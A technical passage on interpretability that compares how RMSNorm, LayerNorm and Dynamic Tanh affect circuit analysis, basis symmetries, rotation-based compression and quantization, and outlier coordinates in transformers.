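With a frozen RMSNorm scale, the link between an earlier feature that writes direction $d$ and a later one that reads direction $e$ is $(e\cdot d)/r$. The scale varies between tokens, but it changes all links into a layer by the same factor and never reverses their signs. Under DyT, the link for small changes is

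$$\sum_i e_i\,\alpha\big(1-\tanh^2(\alpha x_i)\big)\,d_i$$

If $d=(1,1)$ and $e=(1,-1)$, the frozen RMSNorm link is always zero. With $\alpha=0.5$, the DyT link is about 0.46 when the stream is (0, 4) and −0.46 when it is (4, 0), so the link between the same two features can change sign from one token to another.

Small-change links can also be misleading when tanh is saturated. In the vector (3, 4, 12), the third coordinate has a slope of only 0.006. Extrapolating from that slope gives a drop in output of 0.08 when the 12 is removed, but the actual drop is 0.98. Fillingham and colleagues ranked connections in SCALAR using integrated gradients, which average the slope along a path from zero to the feature's actual value. This method is better suited to saturated inputs, although they approximated the average with only five points.

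An analyst can fold DyT's gain and bias into the next layer, but not the tanh. Baroni and colleagues accept that DyT may be better than LN for some purposes, but object that it is still a nonlinear function whose role nobody understands. The examples above support this objection. DyT removes the shared scale, but the model could still compute with the many separate tanh curves, as it could with normalization. Derf has the same advantages and problems.

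### What researchers have found inside DyT models

No one appears to have published a study that traces a particular behavior through the components of a DyT language model. The closest is *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), a study of attention sinks whose co-authors include two of DyT's inventors.

They first traced how sinks form in ordinary Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so its early attention output doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt. That output helps move the token's vector toward a direction that one or two early MLPs strongly amplify, which adds values in the thousands to a few coordinates. These values stay in the residual stream until late MLPs or attention layers cancel them.

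Sun and colleagues found that RMSNorm turns the vectors of different tokens with such extreme values into nearly identical ones. For example, RMSNorm turns (3, 4, 3000) into about (0.002, 0.002, 1.73). Attention heads can then learn to direct spare attention to this predictable signal. The scale is therefore an important part of the mechanism, and a circuit diagram that treats it as a constant would not explain how the signal forms.

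DyT can't do this because a large value in one coordinate doesn't shrink the others. With $\alpha=0.2$, it turns (3, 4, 3000) into about (0.54, 0.66, 1). To see how this affects sinks, Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| | RMSNorm | DyT |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 10.1 | 10.0 |
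| Largest activation | 3,818 | 153 |
| Attention-sink ratio | 46.0% | 61.0% |

The DyT model had much smaller extreme values but more attention sinks, and its heads still used the first token as a stable reference point. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model forms sinks through a mechanism that doesn't depend on normalizing extreme values, but they don't trace that mechanism as a circuit.

Using a DyT model to explain an ordinary one is risky. The two models predict text about equally well and both have attention sinks, but the sinks arise through different mechanisms. An LN-free GPT-2 at least starts from the original model's weights, while a DyT model trained from scratch may have learned different circuits.

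## Which changes of basis leave each design's function unchanged?

An RMSNorm model computes the same function after any rotation or reflection of its residual stream if the weights that read from and write to the stream change to match. With Dynamic Tanh (DyT), the same holds only for reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. With no normalization at all, it holds for every invertible linear map. This three-way comparison appears to be unpublished, but it follows from the layers' formulas, and parts of it have published proofs.

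### The test

To replace every vector $x$ in the residual stream with $Ax$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix, we multiply everything that writes to the stream by $A$, including the embeddings and the output biases. Since $A(x+\Delta)=Ax+A\Delta$, the stream is then multiplied by $A$ at every depth.

The parts that read the stream have to undo the change. Let $N$ be the normalization layer or its replacement, and let $W$ be the matrix that reads its output. If there is an invertible matrix $B$ such that

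$$N(Ax)=B\,N(x)\quad\text{for every }x,$$

then we can replace $W$ with $WB^{-1}$, and the reader gets the same result as before:

$$WB^{-1}N(Ax)=W\,N(x)$$

All queries, keys, values, MLP neurons and logits stay the same, so the model's outputs don't change. For an activation function, *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) calls the set of matrices $A$ that pass this test the function's intertwiner group.

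The larger the set of allowed matrices, the less the architecture singles out any basis. If every rotation is allowed, we can rotate any direction onto the first coordinate axis without changing the function, so nothing in the architecture makes that axis more worth studying than a random direction. If only reordering and sign flips are allowed, each axis can only map to an axis, so the architecture does single out the axes, though training may not put anything meaningful on them.

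### RMSNorm allows every rotation

Rotations and reflections are the orthogonal matrices, which satisfy $Q^\top Q=I$. They preserve length, because $\lVert Qx\rVert^2=x^\top Q^\top Qx=\lVert x\rVert^2$. RMSNorm without its gain divides a vector by a number that depends only on its length, so

$$\text{RMSNorm}(Qx)=\frac{Qx}{\text{RMS}(Qx)}=Q\,\frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}=Q\,\text{RMSNorm}(x)$$

RMSNorm without a learned gain is rotation equivariant, meaning that rotating a vector before or after normalization gives the same result. It therefore passes the test with $B=A=Q$, where $Q$ is the rotation. For example, the vector (2, 0) has an RMS of $\sqrt2$, so RMSNorm turns it into about (1.41, 0), and a 45-degree rotation then gives (1, 1). Rotating first gives about (1.41, 1.41), which also has an RMS of $\sqrt2$, so RMSNorm again gives (1, 1).

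*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) uses this property to prove that rotating the residual stream leaves the function of an entire transformer with RMSNorm unchanged. In the proof, the rotated embeddings produce a rotated stream. Each block undoes the rotation when it reads from the stream and reapplies it when it writes back, and the unembedding undoes it for the last time. Attention and the MLP's activation function are unaffected because they act after the block has undone the rotation.

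The only other freedom is a change of overall scale. If $\text{RMSNorm}(Ax)=B\,\text{RMSNorm}(x)$ for every $x$, then

$$B^{-1}A\,x=\frac{\text{RMS}(Ax)}{\text{RMS}(x)}\,x$$

so $B^{-1}A$ stretches every vector without turning it. A matrix can do that only if it stretches all vectors by the same factor $c$. Therefore $\text{RMS}(Ax)=c\,\text{RMS}(x)$ for every $x$, which makes $A$ an orthogonal matrix times $c$. The change of scale is exact only if $\epsilon$ is negligible, while rotations are exact for any $\epsilon$.

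This freedom affects knowledge distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, compared the activations of one layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with rotated copies of themselves. The summed squared difference reached about 700,000 at a full random rotation, although the next layer could absorb the rotation completely. A student trained to match its teacher coordinate by coordinate would therefore be penalized for a difference that need not affect the output.

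### What the gain and the mean subtraction change

A separate gain for each coordinate breaks equivariance under rotation. Suppose the layer multiplies the second coordinate by 2 after normalizing. Applying the layer to (2, 0) and then rotating by 45° gives (1, 1), but rotating first gives (1, 2). Equivariance under a rotation $Q$ requires $\Gamma Q=Q\Gamma$, where $\Gamma$ is the diagonal matrix of gains, and most rotations don't satisfy this when the gains differ.

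Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proved that if every pair of coordinates has different gains in at least one of the model's normalization layers, the only changes of basis that leave the model's function unchanged are reordering coordinates and flipping their signs. Sweeney checked five public models from the Llama, SmolLM2 and TinyLlama families. In some layers, hundreds of coordinates had the same gain, but no pair of coordinates had equal gains in every layer.

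Folding the gains into the reading matrices removes this restriction. This leaves plain RMSNorm, and a rotation $Q$ changes the matrix that reads its output from $W\Gamma$ to $W\Gamma Q^{-1}$. The gains therefore restrict how the model's weights are stored, but not which rotations preserve its function.

LayerNorm's mean subtraction also restricts which rotations leave the function unchanged. According to *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024), they are the ones that do not change the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Even flipping one sign does not work because it changes the mean, from 7/3 for (3, 4, 0) to 1/3 for (−3, 4, 0). When Sweeney flipped random signs in GPT-2 and adjusted the weights as one would for RMSNorm, the logits changed by about 106. Allowed changes of basis in seven other models changed the logits by less than 0.0002. Folding the mean subtraction into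 the earlier weights turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm, which allows all rotations again.

The mean subtraction may matter little in practice. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, rotated the stream of an untrained transformer with about a million parameters and measured the largest change in its next-token predictions. The change was essentially zero with RMSNorm and very small with LN. An untrained model is a favorable case, though, because LN's gains normally all start at 1 and become unequal only during training.

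### DyT allows only reordering and sign flips

Reordering coordinates or flipping their signs leaves DyT's function unchanged. DyT applies the same curve to every coordinate, so reordering the coordinates before or after the layer gives the same result. Because tanh is an odd function, meaning that $\tanh(-u)=-\tanh(u)$, flipping a coordinate's sign before the layer flips the sign of its output. The gain and bias don't affect this, since they fold into the next layer.

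To see that nothing else passes, suppose that $\tanh(\alpha Ax)=B\tanh(\alpha x)$ for every $x$, and let $a_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$ be the entries of $A$ and $B$. If $x$ has the value $t$ in coordinate $j$ and zeros elsewhere, output $i$ gives

$$\tanh(\alpha a_{ij}t)=b_{ij}\tanh(\alpha t)$$

As $t$ grows, the left side approaches 1, −1 or 0, depending on the sign of $a_{ij}$, and the right side approaches $b_{ij}$. So $b_{ij}$ must be 1, −1 or 0. The two sides must also have the same slope at $t=0$, so $a_{ij}=b_{ij}$.

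If a row of $A$ had two nonzero entries, we could put $t$ or $-t$ in each of those coordinates so that both contributions were positive. The condition would then require

$$\tanh(2\alpha t)=2\tanh(\alpha t)$$

but for large $t$ the left side approaches 1 and the right side approaches 2. Each row therefore has at most one nonzero entry, which is 1 or −1. Since $A$ is invertible, each column also has exactly one. Such a matrix is a signed permutation, which reorders coordinates and flips some of their signs.

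*Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant Neural Functional Networks* (Tran, Tran-Huu et al., 2024) states this result for tanh with the same matrix on both sides, where tanh is the activation function between the layers of an ordinary network. The result extends easily to DyT, which puts the same function between the residual stream and every component that reads from it. MLP neurons already have this restriction on changes of basis, and DyT applies it to the whole residual stream.

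We can rescale the whole residual stream of a DyT model without changing its function if we also adjust $\alpha$. For example, doubling the stream and halving every $\alpha$ leaves $\alpha x$ unchanged. We can't rescale coordinates separately, because each layer has only one $\alpha$.

Derf, the variant that uses the error function, is slightly more restrictive because all coordinates share its learned shift $s$. Flipping the sign of one coordinate would require the opposite shift for that coordinate alone. When $s$ is nonzero, the coordinates can still be reordered, but their signs can only be flipped all together, by changing $s$ to $-s$.

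DyT allows the same transformations as RMSNorm with distinct gains that haven't been folded into the weights. After folding, RMSNorm allows more transformations, but DyT's tanh can't be folded into a matrix.

### How badly DyT breaks under rotation

Rotating a DyT model changes its function, but the size of the change depends on how far the inputs reach into the curved part of tanh. With $\alpha=1$, applying tanh to (2, 0) and then rotating by 45 degrees gives about (0.68, 0.68). Rotating first gives (1.41, 1.41), which tanh maps to (0.89, 0.89). With $\alpha=0.1$, both orders give about (0.140, 0.140).

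The equivariance error expresses this difference relative to the size of the layer's normal output:

$$E(Q,x)=\frac{\lVert N(Qx)-Q\,N(x)\rVert}{\lVert N(x)\rVert}$$

RMSNorm with its gain folded has zero error for every rotation and every vector. In the DyT example, the error is about 30 percent with $\alpha=1$ and 0.7 percent with $\alpha=0.1$.

For small inputs, tanh is close to $\alpha x-(\alpha x)^3/3$. A rotation commutes with the first term, so the error comes from the second:

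$$E(Q,x)\approx\frac{\alpha^2}{3}\cdot\frac{\lVert (Qx)^{3}-Q(x^{3})\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

Here $x^3$ means that each coordinate is cubed separately. Halving all the inputs cuts the error to about a quarter. The formula stops holding when the inputs are large enough for tanh to flatten. In the example with $\alpha=1$, it predicts an error of 67 percent, more than twice the actual error.

No one appears to have published equivariance errors for a trained DyT model. The errors are probably not negligible in models like Verma's small ones, where many tanh inputs were in the flat region. In models with smaller inputs, rotating the basis could leave the function nearly unchanged on most tokens but change it substantially on those with extreme values. An average error could hide this, so reporting the largest errors too would help.

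### Without normalization, any invertible map works

In an LN-free model, nothing stands between the stream and the matrices that read it. The test then holds for every invertible $A$, because a reader $W$ becomes $WA^{-1}$ and

$$(WA^{-1})(Ax)+b=Wx+b$$

Rescaling a single coordinate preserves the function of an LN-free model, but not of a model with RMSNorm or DyT. Suppose we multiply the first coordinate of (3, 4, 0) by 10 and divide the weights that read it by 10. In an LN-free model, the two changes cancel. With RMSNorm, the larger first coordinate raises the divisor, so the second output falls from 1.39 to 0.23. With DyT and $\alpha=0.2$, the second output stays the same, but the first rises only from 0.54 to about 1, so after its weights are divided by 10, the effect on the next layer is the same as lowering that output from 0.54 to 0.10.

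GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, but a change of basis $A$ can affect the two uses differently. A token's vector $e$ must become $Ae$ in the embedding, which writes to the stream, and $(A^{-1})^\top e$ in the unembedding, which reads from it. Assuming the token vectors span the whole space, these are equal for all tokens only if $A$ is orthogonal. For any other $A$, the model also needs separate embedding and unembedding matrices.

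The table summarizes the results but leaves out changes of overall scale, which all these designs allow if $\epsilon$ is negligible and $\alpha$ can change.

| Design | Allowed changes to the stream | What they preserve |
|---|---|---|
| LN-free model, embeddings untied | Any invertible linear map | Products of reading and writing directions |
| RMSNorm, gains folded | Rotations and reflections | Also lengths and angles |
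| LN, mean subtraction left in place, gains folded | Rotations and reflections that keep the all-equal direction on its own line | Also the size of the mean |
| DyT | Reordering and sign flips | Also the size of each coordinate, though not its position |

At GPT-2 Small's width of 768, an invertible matrix has 589,824 adjustable entries, a rotation has 294,528 independent angles, and a signed permutation has no continuous parameters.

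The extra freedom of LN-free models creates a problem for interpretability. Researchers often compare two features by the angle between the directions they write to. Every rotation allowed in an RMSNorm model preserves this angle, but some changes of basis allowed in an LN-free model don't. For example, adding the second coordinate to the first turns the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, without changing the function. Stretching some directions could also change which features a sparse autoencoder finds, because it learns to minimize a squared distance.

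The direct link $e\cdot d$ between a feature that writes direction $d$ and one that reads direction $e$ doesn't depend on the basis, because $A$ and $A^{-1}$ cancel. Although the architecture no longer gives angles any meaning, they may still be informative in the LN-free GPT-2 models, which inherited their coordinates from models with LN and changed them only during brief fine-tuning.

### What engineers use the rotations for

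Ashkboos and colleagues developed their proof to make models smaller. Their method, SliceGPT, runs a model on sample text, finds the directions along which the residual stream varies most, and rotates these onto the coordinate axes. It then deletes the coordinates that vary least, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. The rotation doesn't change the model's function, so only the deletion loses information. SliceGPT removed up to 25 percent of the parameters of LLaMA-2 70B while keeping 99 percent of its performance on zero-shot tasks.

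Directions with little variation can still be important. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) also accounts for how sensitive the output is to each direction. With 30 percent of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct removed, its method gave a perplexity of 30.1, compared with 57.2 for SliceGPT and 11.8 for the full model.

This method wouldn't work on a DyT model without further changes. Signed permutations only reorder coordinates and flip their signs, so one could delete an original coordinate but not a direction that combines several of them.

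Rotations also help with quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits. A 4-bit format has only 16 levels, so one extreme coordinate forces the levels far apart and makes the other coordinates inaccurate. In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) spread such values out with a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same absolute value. In four dimensions, it can turn (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). Because RMSNorm commutes with the rotation, they could build the residual stream's rotation into the model's weights. The 4-bit version of LLaMA-2 70B had a perplexity at most 0.47 higher than the original and used up to 3.89 times less memory during text generation. *ConQuR* (2026) learns its rotations but still depends on RMSNorm commuting with them.

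With DyT, a signed permutation could only turn (8, 0, 0, 0) into something like (0, −8, 0, 0), which is just as hard to quantize. Engineers could still apply a Hadamard matrix after the DyT layer and build its inverse into the next weights, but the model would have to compute the rotation every time it runs. *KroQuant* (Bouquet, Khodamoradi et al., 2026) addresses this problem in image generators whose normalization layers don't commute with such transformations, and limits the extra computation by transforming blocks of 32 coordinates at a time. DyT may have less need for rotation, because tanh keeps its outputs between −1 and 1 before the gain.

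Gong and colleagues' optimizer, ARO, rotates each gradient into a different coordinate system, computes the update there and rotates it back. In models with up to 8 billion active parameters, it reached a given loss about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW and 1.1 times as fast as Muon. They suggest that ARO works because rotating the whole residual stream leaves the loss unchanged.

The evidence for that explanation is mixed. By default, ARO gives every weight matrix its own rotation, while the exact symmetry requires a single shared one. Sharing one rotation across all layers improved one small model's loss from 3.132 to 3.126 but worsened another's from 3.150 to 3.158. DyT would remove the exact symmetry. ARO might still work with DyT, but no one appears to have tested the combination.

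Rotations can also hide text from the company that runs a model. In *Privacy from Symmetry*, Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026) have the user's computer multiply the token embeddings by a secret orthogonal matrix before sending them to a server. The server runs the transformer blocks on the rotated vectors with matching weights, and the user's computer undoes the rotation at the end. To make this exact, they gave each RMSNorm a single gain for all coordinates. In tests on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, the share of tokens that an attacker could identify within ten guesses fell from over 35 percent to at most 1.3 percent, and perplexity rose by 0.4 percent after fine-tuning. The server still has access to the lengths of the vectors, the distances between them and the attention scores, so the method isn't encryption.

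The same scheme would protect a DyT model poorly. The secret transformation could only reorder coordinates and flip their signs, so a server could sort the absolute values in each vector and look for a similar list in the public embedding table. An LN-free model would allow a secret matrix that also hides lengths and distances, although the attention scores would remain visible.

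## Does Dynamic Tanh make single coordinates more meaningful?

Dynamic Tanh (DyT) ties a model's function to its coordinate axes, but that alone doesn't make the coordinates meaningful. A model whose architecture treats the axes as special may still learn nothing special along them, and even if some coordinates do stand out after training, nobody may be able to interpret them. In ordinary transformers, for example, the architecture barely distinguishes the axes, yet a few coordinates develop extreme values during training, and these coordinates seem to carry almost no information about the text.

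### Detecting a privileged basis

In their study of privileged bases, Elhage and colleagues first counted outliers, which they defined as residual-stream values above 6 or below −6. In a model with 200 million parameters, a typical layer had outliers in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates. Because any such threshold is arbitrary, they also used kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For one token's vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates and mean $\mu$,

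$$\kappa(x)=\frac{\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

If no axis is special, each feature should lie along a random direction. Drawing every coordinate from a normal distribution and then rescaling the vector gives such a direction. When several of these vectors are added, the coordinates of the sum are also normally distributed, so their kurtosis is 3. At the other extreme, a $d$-dimensional vector with only one nonzero coordinate has a kurtosis close to $d$.

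The model's residual stream had a kurtosis far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the same vectors, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, so the heavy tails were specific to the original axes.

A kurtosis above 3 indicates a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out. If feature strengths were normally distributed, every feature could have its own axis and the kurtosis would still be 3. Kurtosis also can't show whether a coordinate is meaningful.

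Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause. They ruled out LN because their model with a single-gain RMSNorm, mentioned earlier, had tails at least as heavy. They also considered rounding. Computers lose digits when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large features in separate coordinates. But rotating all the weights of the finished model barely changed its loss of about 3.02.

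They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and another used a different one each time a layer read from or wrote to the stream. Both performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their streams was about 3. In the coordinates that the layers worked in, the heavy tails reappeared with the shared rotation but almost disappeared with separate ones. Outliers therefore seem to grow when many layers use the same axes and reinforce each other. These tests left Adam as the main suspected cause, although Elhage and colleagues couldn't exclude another mechanism.

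### Why Adam favors the axes

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient, $m_i$, and one of the squared gradient, $v_i$. It changes the weight $\theta_i$ by

$$\Delta\theta_i=-\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. On the first step this ratio is close to 1 or −1 for every weight with a noticeable gradient. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 1), plain gradient descent moves along the line through (3, 1), while Adam moves along the line through (1, 1), about 27 degrees away. If we rotate the coordinates so that the same gradient lies on one axis, Adam moves exactly along it. The path of training therefore depends on the coordinates in which the computer stores the weights.

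In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) traces this to Adam's squaring of each gradient entry. Squaring the entries and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first. Reordering them before or after squaring gives the same result, and squaring removes their signs, so reordering and sign flips are the only changes of basis that leave Adam's behavior unchanged. They are also the only ones that DyT allows. Singh proves that a nonlinear function applied to each entry separately can't commute with every rotation, which covers both Adam's first step and DyT's tanh.

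Singh tested this on the queries and keys of attention heads. Attention scores depend only on the product of the query and key weights, so applying the same rotation to both doesn't change the model's output. Two transformers that differed only by such rotations stayed practically identical when trained with gradient descent. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56 percent. The experiment concerns coordinates inside a head, but the argument also applies to the residual stream, because rotating the stream rotates the gradients of the weights that read from it and write to it.

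Changing the optimizer provides more direct evidence. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. They used RMSNorm with one shared gain, and softmax-1, which adds 1 to the denominator so that a head can attend to nothing. They also introduced OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's update in the rotated coordinates and rotates the update back.

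| Optimizer | Normalization | Attention | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | RMSNorm, one gain | softmax-1 | 26.6 | 140.0 |
| SGD with momentum (8 times as many steps) | RMSNorm, one gain | softmax-1 | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum (8 times as many steps) | RMSNorm, one gain | softmax-1 | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one gain | softmax-1 | 26.8 | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, separate gains | softmax-1 | 26.7 | 380.9 |
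| OrthoAdam | LN | softmax-1 | 26.6 | 188.4 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one gain | Ordinary softmax | 27.3 | 323.0 |

SGD (stochastic gradient descent), which treats all directions alike, nearly eliminates the heavy tails. The SGD model with momentum had a lower perplexity than the Adam model, so the difference isn't due to SGD models learning too little. A language model with 12 million parameters trained on TinyStories shows the same contrast at equal loss. Its kurtosis rose more than 100 above the normal distribution's value of 3 with Adam but stayed near 3 with SGD and momentum, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps.

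The last three rows of the table suggest that Adam isn't the only cause of outliers, since separate gains or LN bring them back even under OrthoAdam. Elhage and colleagues had found, however, that removing separate gains or LN didn't get rid of outliers under Adam. Both results make sense if either an axis-dependent optimizer or an axis-dependent layer is enough to produce outliers. Preventing them would then require removing both.

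Ordinary softmax brings outliers back for a different reason, at least in GPT-2-style models. In a longer run with ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam reduced the kurtosis of later tokens from 141.5 to 20.2, but the first token's kurtosis fell only from 514.9 to 446.4. Much of the remaining kurtosis therefore came from the long first-token vector associated with attention sinks. In a Llama-style model, OrthoAdam alone left the kurtosis of later tokens near 170, but adding softmax-1 reduced it to 6.9.

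Adam also benefits from the usual axes. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that when they randomly rotated the whole weight space, Adam trained GPT-2 16 percent more slowly and an image transformer 96 percent more slowly. Rotating only the weights that lead to the same output neuron did no harm. But GPT-2 trained faster still in coordinates calculated from the gradients, so the fact that the usual axes help Adam doesn't suggest that they are meaningful to a person.

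### Outliers as a volume control

Outlier coordinates may help the model without representing anything in the text. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes "residual sinks", fixed coordinates that have unusually large values on nearly every token. Qiu, Huang and colleagues found these sinks in four large open models, including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3. Residual sinks differ from the extreme values on the first token, and they persist in models whose design prevents those extreme values.

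Their explanation is that the model uses a large coordinate to raise RMSNorm's divisor and shrink all the others, as the 12 does in (3, 4, 12). If the third coordinate's gain were 0.004, its output would be only about 0.006, so its main effect would be to shrink the other two. Qiu and colleagues found this pattern in a trained model, where coordinate 304 had persistently large values and a gain as low as 0.004, while most gains were close to 1.

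To test the explanation, they gave models other ways to rescale. In a model with two billion parameters, they multiplied each coordinate by a learned number just before RMSNorm. The model could then increase RMSNorm's divisor without storing a large value in the residual stream. The largest activation fell from 2,800 to 640, and the loss improved slightly, from 1.957 to 1.954. Adding learned gates after RMSNorm, which rescale its output directly, reduced the largest activation to 430 and the loss to 1.951.

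Simply capping the values worked less well. In a model with ordinary attention, training diverged when the cap was 100 or lower. A model with gated attention, which can reduce its own output, could train with a cap as low as 10, and its loss was only 0.003 higher.

Kaul and colleagues, by contrast, suspect that outlier coordinates are a by-product of the optimizer, and they removed the outliers without making the finished models worse. The two accounts are compatible if outliers are useful but replaceable. Softmax-1 gives attention heads another way to limit their output, much as Qiu and colleagues' gates do, so outliers may have been less useful in Kaul and colleagues' models. Both accounts imply that the most conspicuous coordinates in an ordinary transformer are poor places to look for readable features, because their values hardly depend on the input.

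### Fewer outliers under DyT

If outliers serve to rescale the other coordinates, a DyT model should not need them, because it has no shared divisor. Qiu and colleagues tested this with models of about two billion parameters, trained on 120 billion tokens.

| Model | Learning rate | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 0.0043 | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| DyT | 0.0005 | 73 | 2.216 |
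| RMSNorm, gated attention | 0.0043 | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| DyT, gated attention | 0.002 | 32 | 2.041 |
| RMSNorm, gated attention and gated normalization | 0.0043 | 430 | 1.951 |
| DyT, gated attention and gated DyT | 0.002 | 53 | 1.969 |

DyT reduced the largest activation by a factor of about 80 and raised the loss by 0.252 (the paper prints 0.259). Adding gates to both attention and DyT cut the gap to 0.018. Qiu and colleagues take this as evidence that DyT models do worse because they can't rescale.

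The drop in outliers is convincing because it matches the one in Sun and colleagues' larger models. The effect on loss is less clear, because DyT without gates diverged at every learning rate Qiu and colleagues tried except the lowest. That rate was about a ninth of the one used for RMSNorm, and training at such a low rate could itself raise the loss. The DyT models from Sun and colleagues and from Zhu and colleagues also lacked these gates but predicted text about as well as RMSNorm models. Evidently, a large language model can do well without outlier-driven rescaling, even if the rescaling makes training easier.

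The design more closely tied to its axes has fewer outliers, which is possible because large outliers are only one possible sign of a privileged basis. Readable coordinates are another. Suppose one coordinate in a model is 1 for French text and −1 otherwise, and another does the same for program code. Both would be perfectly readable without being outliers. A coordinate that is always 3,000 would be an extreme outlier but would reveal nothing about the text.

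A stream with a lower maximum can still have heavy tails, because kurtosis depends on how large a coordinate is relative to the others. In a stream with 2,048 coordinates, one value of 73 among normally distributed values with a standard deviation of 1 would give a kurtosis of about 1,000. Qiu and colleagues report the largest activations of their DyT models but not the kurtosis, so their figures don't show whether the streams look the same after a rotation.

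### Does tanh pull features toward the axes?

In principle, tanh could push features either toward the axes or away from them. Features on a single axis keep their direction as they get stronger, while most others change direction. This makes single-axis features easier for later layers to recognize, which favors putting features on axes.

Saturation, however, favors spreading strong features across several coordinates. Without saturation, a DyT layer with $\alpha=0.2$ would scale a feature of strength 8 to a length of 1.6. If the feature lies on a single axis, tanh turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (0.92, 0, 0, 0), which is 42 percent shorter than 1.6. If it is spread evenly over four coordinates, (4, 4, 4, 4) becomes (0.66, 0.66, 0.66, 0.66), which has a length of 1.33 and is only 17 percent shorter. A model that needs to preserve differences in strength could therefore do better by not aligning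 strong features with single coordinates.

MLP neurons are a useful precedent because each has always had its own nonlinear function, but many neurons in language models still respond to several unrelated things. This is a main reason researchers use sparse autoencoders. A residual stream with a few thousand coordinates probably has to represent many more features than that, so most features couldn't have their own coordinate under any design.

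Experiments on small networks give some idea of how strongly tanh makes a network depend on its coordinate axes. In *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026) trained 16-layer networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Each layer computes $h+\tanh(gWh)$, where $h$ is the running vector, $W$ is a weight matrix and $g$ is a fixed input gain with a role like $\alpha$'s. They measured equivariance error by rotating the inputs of the trained network's tanh functions. Their measure uses squared distances, so the table also gives its square root, which is comparable to the equivariance error $E(Q,x)$ defined earlier for DyT.

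| Input gain $g$ | Squared equivariance error | Square root | Alignment of adjacent layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.635 | 0.80 | 0.862 | 96.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.595 | 0.77 | 0.651 | 97.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.523 | 0.72 | 0.604 | 97.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.373 | 0.61 | 0.642 | 97.1% |
| 0.02 | 0.121 | 0.35 | 0.952 | 93.0% |

Cutting the gain by a factor of 50 reduces the error only from about 80 to 35 percent. The error would fall with the square of the gain if the inputs to the tanh were small, but in these networks more than 90 percent of the tanh outputs were saturated at a gain of 1. Jeong and colleagues also trained a new network for each gain, and a network can offset a smaller gain by producing larger inputs to the tanh. A small $\alpha$ therefore doesn't guarantee that a trained DyT model is nearly unaffected by rotation.

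The alignment column shows how similar the main input directions of neighboring layers' weight matrices are, where 1 means identical. Without an activation function, each layer's coordinates can rotate separately without changing the network's output. They drift apart under Adam, so the alignment is only about 0.26. A nonlinear function that breaks rotational symmetry keeps the layers in the same coordinates. Alignment is mostly closer for activation functions with a larger equivariance error. The gain of 0.02 is an exception, which Jeong and colleagues attribute to weight updates concentrated in one direction.

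Shared coordinates would be necessary for a coordinate to mean the same thing throughout a DyT model, but they don't make it understandable. Jeong and colleagues also ran each gain only once, and their results transfer poorly to transformers. Their tanh networks add the output of tanh directly to the residual stream, while DyT applies tanh to each layer's input and multiplies the result by a full weight matrix before it reaches the stream. Jeong and colleagues trained transformers too, but never with tanh.

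### Are ordinary models random rotations of each other?

If training leaves the axes of ordinary transformers mostly arbitrary, two models trained from different starting points should store the same features in different directions. McCann (2026) claims in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that the residual streams of such models differ by essentially a random rotation. The evidence comes from a 104,000-parameter toy model that tracks nested brackets and from nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70M.

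McCann applied a sparse autoencoder trained on one model to the activations of another, and it reconstructed them less accurately than always guessing the average activation would. McCann then fitted the single rotation that best maps one model's activations onto the other's. After this rotation, the autoencoder explained almost as much of the variance as it did in the model it was trained on (the shares differed by at most 0.025). This is good evidence that the models contain similar information in different coordinates.

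The evidence that the rotation is random is weaker. For a random rotation $R$ in $d$ dimensions, the Frobenius distance $\lVert R-I\rVert_F$ (the square root of the sum of squared differences between the entries) should be close to $\sqrt{2d}$, and McCann's rotations match this to within 0.1 percent in Pythia. But a random signed permutation $P$ would match it too, since

$$\lVert P-I\rVert_F^2=2d-2\,\text{tr}(P)$$

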